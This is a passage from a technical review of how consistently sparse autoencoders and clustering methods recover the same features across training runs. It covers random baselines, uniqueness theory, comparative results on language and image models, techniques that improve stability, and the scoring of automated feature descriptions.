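The adjusted Rand index uses shuffled labels as its baseline. Shuffling the coordinates instead produces new data for the method to cluster. With the earlier car and apple photos, this could produce an activation that is fully both "car" and "apple", which never occurs in the real data. This baseline matters for comparing different numbers of clusters, because von Luxburg shows that the disagreement between runs rises with the number of clusters even for evenly scattered points, which favors the smallest number. Dividing the disagreement by its value on the shuffled data corrects for this, though she says that in her experience the correction often has no effect.

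For dictionaries, the baseline depends on the number of features as well as the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, as Jedryszek and Crook note. But a stability test picks the best match from a whole dictionary. The expected best cosine among *n* random directions in *d* dimensions is roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

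With 16,384 features in 512 dimensions, this gives 0.19, slightly above the exact value of about 0.17. So an average best match of 0.2 would be hardly better than chance, even though it is nearly six times the typical cosine between two random directions.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives the baseline more precisely and reports scores as multiples of it. In SAEs trained on a small 128-dimensional network, the average best match eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value, so the random value was about 0.30. Multiples help when comparing layers of different widths, because the same cosine is weaker evidence of stability in a narrower layer.

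Measured stability also depends on when in training the test is done. Liu found that the reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Testing as soon as the loss looks flat may therefore underestimate stability. Early testing can also overestimate stability, because restarting dead features briefly raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10 before it fell below the level reached without restarting.

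Randomly rotating a dictionary tests for the same kind of chance agreement while preserving how its features are arranged, including any crowded regions. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of two dictionaries, no pair of features reached 0.7. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for matches above that threshold in a wide layer, although it can still raise an average that includes many poor matches.

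The appropriate control for testing whether training produced the stable features is an untrained network, as it was for Elman's tree. Random directions and rotations can't show this, because two SAEs fitted to the same activations may agree due to strong structure that came from the inputs or the architecture. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so only the stability test clearly separated the trained network from the random one.

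### When a sparse factorisation has only one answer

Repeated runs could return the same dictionary because only one dictionary fits the data. Song and colleagues base their case for stable SAEs on a result of this kind. It uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest set of its directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If no activation uses more than *k* features, each activation has a unique code when:

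$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

To see why, suppose that a weighted sum of 2*k* or fewer directions is zero. Moving up to *k* of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for the same activation, each with at most *k* features. For example, any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the spark of the pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition* is 3. That is enough if only one feature is active at a time, but if two can be active, together they could produce exactly the same activation as a third.

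The spark condition makes the codes unique for a given dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt an existing theorem to show when the dictionary is also unique. Two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features, if both satisfy the spark condition and both exactly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied set of activations with at most *k* active features per activation.

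Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, three of them active in each of 50,000 examples. They trained SAEs with five seeds and measured how well the learned features matched the true ones. TopK SAEs scored 0.97, while standard SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. Agreement between runs rose along with recovery of the true features, and the two measures ended at similar values.

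Random directions match quite well in so few dimensions. A dictionary of 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE's low score means it had found almost nothing. The cause may be its ReLU rather than its L1 penalty, because about half of the true strengths were negative and a ReLU can't produce negative numbers. The comparison shows that a sparse method can recover a unique dictionary, but it is weak evidence that TopK is generally more stable than L1. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found L1 more stable than TopK.

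The theorem also requires far more data than anyone has. The number of examples that guarantees a unique answer is:

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

where *n* is the number of features. For the artificial data this is 940,800, so the TopK SAEs succeeded with about a twentieth of the guaranteed number. For an SAE with 16,384 features and 64 active at once, it has more than 360 digits. Success with much less data is clearly possible, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

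Even when the theorem guarantees that a single answer exists, a real SAE may miss it. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the spark condition, but their proof assumes that the encoder exactly recovers any code with up to *k* features from the activation the decoder produces. An encoder that calculates each reading in a single linear step can do this for every pair of features only if each detector reads zero on all the other features' directions. The number of features that meet this requirement can't exceed the number of units in the layer, so an SAE with a larger dictionary can't satisfy the assumption once two features can be active together. In the earlier red apple example, the encoder failed to recover the code because it chose "apple" and "red apple" for an activation made of "apple" and "red".

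Runs disagree when the dictionary is the wrong size, even if much of what they find is correct. With 80 true features and 160 learned ones, Song and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. Several learned features could approximate the same true one, and these approximations varied between runs. The score against the true features also counts only the 80 best matches, while the score between runs includes the surplus features. With 800 true features and only 80 learned ones, the scores fell to 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 between runs.

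Averages also hide differences between common and rare features. When Song and colleagues varied how often groups of true features occurred, a group's share of the dictionary grew in proportion to its frequency raised to the power of about 1.4, so a group four times as common as another received about seven times as many learned features. Researchers should therefore report scores for common and rare features separately.

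Gerasimov and colleagues tested a dictionary in which some of the features violate the spark condition. They generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 true features, with eight active at a time. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Training runs with different seeds almost always recovered the 80 general features, but the features learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so many combinations of the 20 features produce identical activations. The runs recovered the plane itself more consistently than the features within it. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, though not that it causes all the instability in language models.

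### Why a wrong clustering can be stable

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) shows that choosing the number of clusters that gives the most stable result often fails. The argument for choosing this way is that different runs will disagree if the number is wrong, because they will split different real clusters if it is too large and merge different ones if it is too small.

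Some clustering methods, including an ideal version of k-means, always find the clustering with the lowest error. With enough inputs, the error measured on a sample is close to the error on the full population. If one clustering of the population has a lower error than any substantially different one, every large sample leads to something close to it. The runs then agree, whether or not the number of clusters is right.

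Points spread evenly along a line contain no clusters. But for any number *k*, dividing the line into *k* equal pieces gives a lower error than any other division into *k* pieces, so ideal k-means with *k* = 7 finds the same seven "clusters" in every large sample.

Another example has two real clusters, one spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other from 12 to 16. With *k* = 3, ideal k-means has to split one of them. If each holds half the points, splitting either one gives an average squared error of 0.833, so different samples lead to different answers. If the left cluster holds 49% of the points and the right 51%, splitting the right one gives 0.823 and splitting the left one gives 0.843. With a large enough sample, k-means will then always split the right cluster. This shift of one percentage point makes the three-cluster answer stable, even though there are still only two real clusters.

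In practice, k-means doesn't always find the lowest error, and von Luxburg argues that this makes stability partly useful as a guide to choosing the number of clusters, *k*. If *k* is too large, the extra starting centre may land in a different cluster on each run, and it tends to stay there. For two well-separated bell-shaped clusters and *k* = 3, with a suitable method for choosing the starting centres, k-means splits one cluster in about half the runs and the other in the rest. If *k* is too small, the result may be stable or unstable. In von Luxburg's example, three bell-shaped clusters are centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). With *k* = 2 and equal cluster sizes, k-means nearly always merges the top two, so the wrong number looks stable. When the top-right cluster holds 60% of the points and the others 20% each, k-means sometimes merges the top two and sometimes the left two.

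Keeping the best of several k-means runs, as is usual, weakens this defense of stability, because it brings the method closer to the ideal version and makes a wrong number of clusters more likely to look stable. Von Luxburg also limits the conclusions to data with around ten clusters, but analyses of neural networks often use hundreds. Stability is a much weaker reason to accept a setting than instability is to reject one. Instability is a good reason because the boundaries of unstable clusters tend to run through dense regions of points.

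*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* proposes a second requirement, that no cluster should itself have a stable division. This would reject *k* = 2 for the three bell-shaped clusters, because the merged pair divides cleanly in two. The requirement helps catch clusters that are too broad, but it can also reject a genuine cluster that is elongated, since cutting it across the middle may be the single best division.

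The same problem affects dictionaries. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation of absorption, the L1 penalty favoured the wrong features regardless of the seed. Training more SAEs with the same loss would probably repeat the mistake.

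## How stable extracted features have proved, and what improves them

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations can learn largely different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two SAEs, each with about 131,000 features, on a feed-forward block of the language model Llama 3 8B. Both training runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, but the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

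Other studies report very different figures. One, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), covers the language model Pythia-160M and DINOv2, the image model Fel and colleagues used. All the SAEs in the table are TopK SAEs.

| Study | Network | Dictionary size | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Features whose encoder and decoder matchings agree, both with cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
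| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | The same | 42% |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Average cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.54 |
| Nelson and colleagues | DINOv2 | 4,096 | The same | 0.84 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | The same | 0.81 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | The same (PW-MCC) | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance of a best match of at least 0.7 in another run, from 96 SAEs | 0.75 |
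| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Features with a best match of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64%, 56% and 3%, with 64, 128 and 256 features active |

### Why the figures do not share a scale

The results include shares of features, average cosines and a probability, and none of these converts into another. Even one set of SAEs can give several answers. In the 96 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, a feature had a match in any one other run 75% of the time on average. The share with a match in both of two other runs, which is the test that Lim and colleagues used, must then lie between 56% and 75%. The lower figure is 0.75 squared and applies if every feature is equally likely to return, while the higher one applies if each feature returns either always or never. By the study's own definition of stable, a match in at least 95% of the other runs, the figure is 52%.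 (Another comparison in the paper gives 45% for what looks like the same setting.)

Measured stability depends as much on the training recipe as on the score used. Fel and colleagues got 0.54 on DINOv2 and Nelson and colleagues got 0.84, though both matched features one-to-one and averaged the cosines. Nelson and colleagues used a dictionary twice as large, with 40 active features instead of about 200, and followed the recipe of Gao and colleagues, including its measures against dead features. They remark that stability depended heavily on the recipe.

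Results for Pythia-70M differ even more between studies. Jedryszek and Crook, who used no weight penalty, found a decoder match above 0.7 for fewer than 10% of features in the model's third layer. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features in the same layer met a stricter rule. The first study used a larger dictionary, but the amount of training may matter more. Of the features that Lim and colleagues could label as either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after training on 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

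Small changes in procedure can also affect the result. In an earlier post, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia-160M comparison for which the two later reported 42%.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the researchers can hold everything else fixed. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096 and 55% in one of 32,768, though the largest dictionary also had twice as many active features.

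However, the effect of dictionary size varies. When Gerasimov and colleagues made the dictionary four times larger, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2. In GPT-2, the unstable share also varied with depth, from 22% in layer 4 to 3% in layer 10 at the original dictionary size.

The studies also disagree about the older SAEs with an L1 penalty. Fel and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues all found them more stable than TopK SAEs. On GPT-2, 81% of the L1 SAEs' features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity, but the L1 SAEs explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M. Their L1 SAEs had more features that almost never fired, which lowered the stability score because it was averaged over the whole dictionary.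 Three of the four results favour the L1 penalty, but a stability score can depend on how many nearly dead features it includes.

### Matching directions and matching activity

All the scores in the table compare directions, but researchers usually identify a feature by the inputs that activate it. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, two features can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, or be active on exactly the same inputs but have directions at right angles.

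Two SAEs can learn similar features but activate different ones on the same token. Nelson and colleagues matched the features of two Pythia-160M dictionaries with an average cosine of 0.81, then compared which features were active on each token. The Jaccard overlap was 0.40. With 40 features active per token in each run, this means that about 23 were shared and the other 17 were replaced in the second run. Some of the replaced features were not negligible, since the difference between the two runs' codes for the same token was about half as long as a typical code.

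Matches can also be partial. Suvorikova and colleagues give each feature a weight, its average squared strength. They then find the way to move one dictionary's weight onto the other's with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty is larger between features that fire on different tokens. In two SAEs trained on a very small language model, one feature from each SAE responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's weight. The second feature apparently covered most of what the first did and something else besides, which a yes-or-no matching rule would not show.

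### What separates stable from unstable features

Very rare features are less stable. Song and colleagues grouped the features of their Pythia-160M SAE by how often they fired and averaged the cosines of the matched pairs:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
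| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Yet Lim and colleagues found frequency to be a poor predictor of stability in Pythia-70M, and no better than chance in GPT-2. These results can be reconciled with Song and colleagues' because Lim and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million, which removes most of the range where Song and colleagues found the lowest cosines. Frequency seems to identify the features that are too rare to learn reliably, but it is a much weaker predictor of stability among the others. Paulo and Belrose also found that many features without a counterpart fired more often than typical shared ones.

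Stable and unstable features differ more clearly in content. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features of a GPT-2 SAE. Typical unstable features responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable ones responded to phrases like "so as to", reflexive pronouns or words about peace and calmness. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions of 100 features, half of them stable, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 as stable or unstable.

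Unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues masked randomly chosen features (set them to zero) and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token using the reconstruction. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers masked four unstable features for each stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Masking the unstable features still did far less damage on both measures.

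These are averages over ordinary text, so a feature for a rare word fragment might matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires and still barely change the average. The result may still help explain why such features vary, because if the loss hardly depends on a feature, training does little to favor one version of it over another.

Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern in several language models. They sorted each dictionary's features by average squared strength. The strongest features, which made up half of the total squared strength, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement between runs, while the weakest, which made up a tenth, accounted for 28% to 40%.

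### Unstable features share a region

Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability in GPT-2 resembles the previous section's example of rotated directions, in that each run covers the same region of activation space but divides it into different features.

Their evidence includes the overlap between different runs' unstable features, described earlier, and the number of dimensions the features span. They calculated an effective dimension, which gives less weight to dimensions along which the features hardly vary, for equally large sets of stable and unstable features. The stable features spread over about 80% of the layer's 768 dimensions and the unstable ones over 59% to 65%. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions. It was far from perfect, but it worked about as well on another run as on the one it was trained on.

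Something in GPT-2's activations therefore affects where the unstable features lie. The region they occupy has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions, so much of the overlap between runs would occur by chance. The finding is still good evidence that the unstable features are not just noise.

Their work on pooling features, described below, gives another reason not to dismiss unstable features. When they built a dictionary from features that returned often and trained it briefly, some of the features moved towards less stable directions, which evidently helped with reconstruction.

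### Features in crowded regions return more often

Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more likely to return in another run than isolated ones. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, and this measure was the best single predictor of stability. They had expected the most crowded features to be the least stable, because two runs can divide a region differently.

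Lim and colleagues tested whether the result comes from the matching rule, since a feature in a crowded region might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. They compared the activity of matched features on the same tokens. If crowded features were matching the wrong partners, their activations should agree less than those of isolated features. The median correlation was instead higher for crowded features, at 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of stable features and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth.

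The researchers also tested whether crowding predicts matches to any dictionary with a similar arrangement. They randomly rotated the other dictionary, as in their chance baseline, and labelled the features with the highest cosines after rotation as "stable". Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance.

These tests are good evidence that the matches are not accidental. They don't refute the shared-region account of Gerasimov and colleagues, because that account concerns unmatched features and the activity test covered matched ones.

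The reason crowding helps is less clear. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts to which every run devotes many features. Another possibility is that isolated features have learned less. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a feature that has barely moved from its random start will have no close neighbours and no match in another run. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers' classifier, which uses crowding and five other statistics, separated stable from unstable features best after only 50 million tokens, when most features had not yet settled.

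### Is consistency a reasonable standard?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. Training more SAEs did not produce such a list. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained. Unmatched features can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was accurate enough to pick out the right examples 87% of the time. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of foreign words.

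Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency across runs as a standard to meet. Naming features takes a lot of work, which researchers must repeat if the dictionary changes with each run. Explanations of how features combine are also hard to check if nobody else can find the same features. Song and colleagues respond to the objection that useful work doesn't need perfect consistency by agreeing that a single run is fine for exploration, but they want measured stability for stronger claims, such as those about causes or safety.

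The two sides differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Song and colleagues found that 83% of matched pairs in their Pythia-160M SAEs had cosines above 0.58, so most features recurred in some form, but a sizeable minority did not. This figure is favourable because they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose used a larger dictionary, a different part of the model and a stricter matching rule, and found that a smaller share of features recurred.

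Better consistency also wouldn't answer Paulo and Belrose's main point, because a different dictionary size or loss can produce a different set of features even when each set is perfectly repeatable. Two SAEs can have different features and both describe the network correctly. For example, one may have a feature for words that start with "L" while another has separate features for the uppercase and lowercase letter. Nelson and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that if two SAEs reveal different candidate mechanisms, they cannot both be correct.

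It is therefore sensible to require consistency for a claim about a particular feature, but consistency doesn't show that the dictionary lists the network's own parts. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Reporting how often each feature reappears would be more useful for anyone who discusses individual features. Someone who only uses an SAE to find suspicious inputs, and then checks those inputs in another way, doesn't need this figure.

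### Training for longer

The simplest way to make features more stable is to keep training after the reconstruction loss has levelled off, because agreement between seeds can keep rising long afterwards. On one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu found that dictionaries of very different sizes were all between 4.3 and 4.7 times as consistent as random ones after training for long enough. Some of the reported effects of dictionary size may therefore come from stopping training too early, since a larger dictionary has more features to train.

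More training reduces instability but doesn't eliminate it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at around 8%. The share of stable features was still rising, but more and more slowly.

### Keeping features close to the data

An ordinary SAE can place a feature's direction anywhere. The archetypal SAE, developed by Fel and colleagues, requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

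$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

Each row of *A* is an activation, and each row of *D* is a feature's direction. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data.

In the earlier example of four weak-red photos, every weighted average of the raw activations contains some "car" or some "apple", so the constraint rules out a pure "red" direction. After centring, the red car becomes (1.5, 1, −1.5) and the red apple becomes (−1.5, 1, 1.5). Their average is (0, 1, 0), which is pure "red". How the data is prepared therefore determines which features an archetypal SAE can learn. Fel and colleagues standardised their data.

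Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the researchers first used k-means to reduce them to 32,000 centres. They also let each direction move a short distance away from its average. On DINOv2, this relaxed version raised the average cosine between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and lowered the variance explained only from 89.5% to 89.3%. In the collage test, it detected objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for the TopK SAE.

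The result on the collages is impressive because it measures something other than agreement between runs. The stability figure needs more caution. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts at the k-means centre with the same number. If all four runs used the same list of centres, they started from the same dictionary, which explains some of their agreement. A stricter test would recompute the centres for each run from a different sample of images.

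The method has also yet to prove itself on text. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on language-model activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights of a TopK SAE. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty affected only the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed the strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

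In the SAEs with 40 active features, the penalty reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features, the obvious comparison.

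The researchers also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes, to see whether the text changes as expected from the feature's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised SAE. However, they could steer only with features that had a valid description, which included all 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE. If the other 115 had all failed, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8.0%, only slightly above the ordinary SAE's.

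### Changing the codes and the encoder

Nelson and colleagues changed TopK so that it keeps the *k* readings furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. One feature can then represent two opposite directions, which would otherwise need two features. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between dictionaries rose from 0.81 to 0.87, and the overlap between active features rose from 0.40 to 0.63. The reconstruction error also rose slightly, from 0.166 to 0.177. On DINOv2, the overlap hardly changed. The change also makes features harder to name, because each one may now stand for two things, as a principal component can.

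The researchers then added a penalty for directions that overlap when they are active together. This made the active features more consistent on DINOv2 but less so on Pythia-160M. Their most elaborate version also replaced the encoder's single step with five. On artificial data it recovered almost the same dictionary every time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999. On both real networks it had the lowest reconstruction error of all the versions but was less stable than an ordinary TopK SAE, so success on artificial data is a poor guide to stability on real activations.

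### Pooling features from several runs

Another approach is to keep the features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature appeared across the runs. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent features and trained it on about 2 million more tokens.

This SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well. The drop in unstable features partly follows from the method, since the researchers selected features that reappeared. The reconstruction result is more informative, because it shows that a dictionary can be much more stable with little loss in reconstruction. The average score for automatic descriptions of the features also rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The pooled SAE did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific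 information by switching off features.

Most of the extra computation goes into training the additional SAEs, although a modest number was enough to remove most of the unstable features. Matching features one-to-one requires more computation still. EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 features. Pooling also discards rare features that only one run found, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, so it is better suited to someone who wants a reliable vocabulary than to someone looking for unusual behaviour.

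### Training on text the model wrote

Researchers usually train SAEs on text collected from elsewhere, some of which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *FaithfulSAE* reports that features are more stable across seeds when the SAE is trained on text the model itself generates. This method is easy to try because it needs no change to the SAE. The likely drawback is that features for text the model has to read but rarely writes, such as badly garbled text, may never appear in the dictionary.

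### Predicting stability from one run

Training several SAEs may take too much compute for a large model, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would return in others. They trained a simple classifier on six statistics for each feature: its crowding, how often it fires, its average strength when it fires, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, and the length and constant of its encoder row.

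They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Pythia-70M it scored 0.87. Crowding alone scored 0.82, and frequency alone 0.61.

The classifier also worked on other networks without new labels:

| Applied to | Classifier from Pythia-70M | Classifier trained on that network |
|---|---|---|
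| Pythia-160M | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

These scores require rescaling each statistic to the new network's range. Without rescaling, the score on GPT-2 was 0.41, worse than guessing, because one statistic varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. A classifier fitted to an SAE trained on 50 million tokens also did badly on an SAE trained on a billion, scoring at most 0.70.

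The task was easier than the one a researcher would face, because Lim and colleagues left out the features that are hardest to classify, those that matched in one of the other runs but not both. The method also doesn't show whether a stable feature is correct. It is best used to decide which features to examine more closely, with a second or third run to confirm the important ones.

### Categories across separately trained networks

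All these results come from training SAEs repeatedly on one network. Whether different networks form the same categories is a separate question, and there is less evidence on individual features.

The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they improve. According to Lim and colleagues' summary of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), most of the apparent convergence in global similarity disappeared after a correction for chance, but the similarity of local neighbourhoods remained. For instance, two networks might both place a cat photo closest to other cat photos but differ in how far they place cats from trucks.

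If this is right, small groups of very similar inputs are the categories most likely to recur in another network. How these groups combine into larger ones is less reliable because it depends on longer distances. That would be a reason to trust the lowest branches of a tree like Elman's more than the top split, which people usually find most interesting.

Lim and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found similar SAE feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. Similar spaces don't guarantee that each feature has a counterpart, just as two runs on GPT-2 can share a region without sharing the features in it. The successful transfer of the stability classifier is even weaker evidence of shared features. It suggests that stable features have similar statistics in different networks, but features with similar statistics could represent entirely different things.

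## Naming a category and testing whether the network uses it

Even a feature that appears in every run is at first just a numbered direction with no label. To label it, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. Because a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, a language model normally reads the passages and writes the descriptions.

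A description makes a prediction about where the feature fires, which researchers can check on new text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to do this. In each, a language model acts as judge and sees only the description and some passages:

| Test | What the judge has to work out |
|---|---|
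| Detection | Which passages contain a token that activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it |
| Simulation | How strongly the feature fires on each token |

Simulation is scored by the correlation between the predicted and real strengths, and costs much more to run than the other two.

### Scoring one description

Suppose the description is "names of rivers", and a detection test uses 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 on which it doesn't. The judge picks 45 of the first group, which are hits, and 5 of the second, which are false alarms. The hit rate is 90%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and 90 of the 100 answers are correct.

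Far fewer than half the passages in ordinary text are about rivers. If the feature fires in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 passages contain 100 on which it fires. A judge that picks 90% of those and 10% of the rest gets 90 hits and 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the passages it picks are right. A balanced test shows that the description separates passages where the feature fires from those where it doesn't, but not that someone could use the description to find the feature in a large corpus.

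A stricter judge would have fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. Researchers therefore often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Lim and colleagues also used for their stability classifier. Here, AUROC is the chance that the judge rates a random active passage above a random inactive one.

The choice of inactive passages also matters. If a feature fires only on "Paris" and its description is "cities", the judge will find every active passage and make few mistakes on random inactive ones, because most of those don't mention a city. Only inactive passages about other cities would show that the description is too broad.

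### Strong and weak activations

The strongest examples can give a misleading impression of what a feature does. In this invented case, the "rivers" feature fires on 1,000 tokens:

| Strength | Tokens | Tokens that fit "names of rivers" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| Medium | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Weak | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 268 (27%) |

Someone who reads the top 20 examples will probably see only rivers, although the name is wrong for almost three quarters of the tokens. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind include weak activations that don't seem interpretable in their list of known SAE flaws. The remedy is to sample examples from several bands of activation strength, both when writing the description and when scoring it. If the name holds only for strong activations, it should be given with the threshold above which it holds.

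Averaging scores over features can hide a similar problem. Suppose 90 features each fire on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9, while 10 features each fire on one token in 100 and score 0.6. The average score is 0.87, but the ten common features account for more than 90% of all firings. Weighting each score by how often the feature fires, as Smith and colleagues suggest, gives 0.62. The weighted figure is closer to the typical score of the features active on an ordinary sentence.

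### Good descriptions from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether description scores can distinguish a trained network from a random one. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each Pythia language model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first version was the normal trained model. The second had new random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere, and the fourth was the model before training. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token was represented by a different vector each time it appeared.

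Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had units, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers sampled 100 features per SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC curves of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively poorly only in small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results.

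A network with random weights turns the word "Tuesday" into much the same activation each time, so an SAE can find a "Tuesday" feature, and "the word Tuesday" is an accurate description of it. To check whether this was happening, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, where it tended to be lower, so the random models' features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

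A high score therefore shows that the description predicts where the feature fires. It doesn't show that training created the feature, let alone that the network uses it. The experiment also doesn't show that SAEs find only what a random network contains, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. They tested one family of models, and they cite work on chess-playing networks in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure after training. Anyone who reports description scores should run the same procedure on a randomised copy of the network and compare the scores. Stability across seeds may distinguish trained from randomised networks when description scores do not, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2.

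A later test randomised the SAE instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they let each decoder direction move, but only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its random start. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well as the fully trained ones:

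| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
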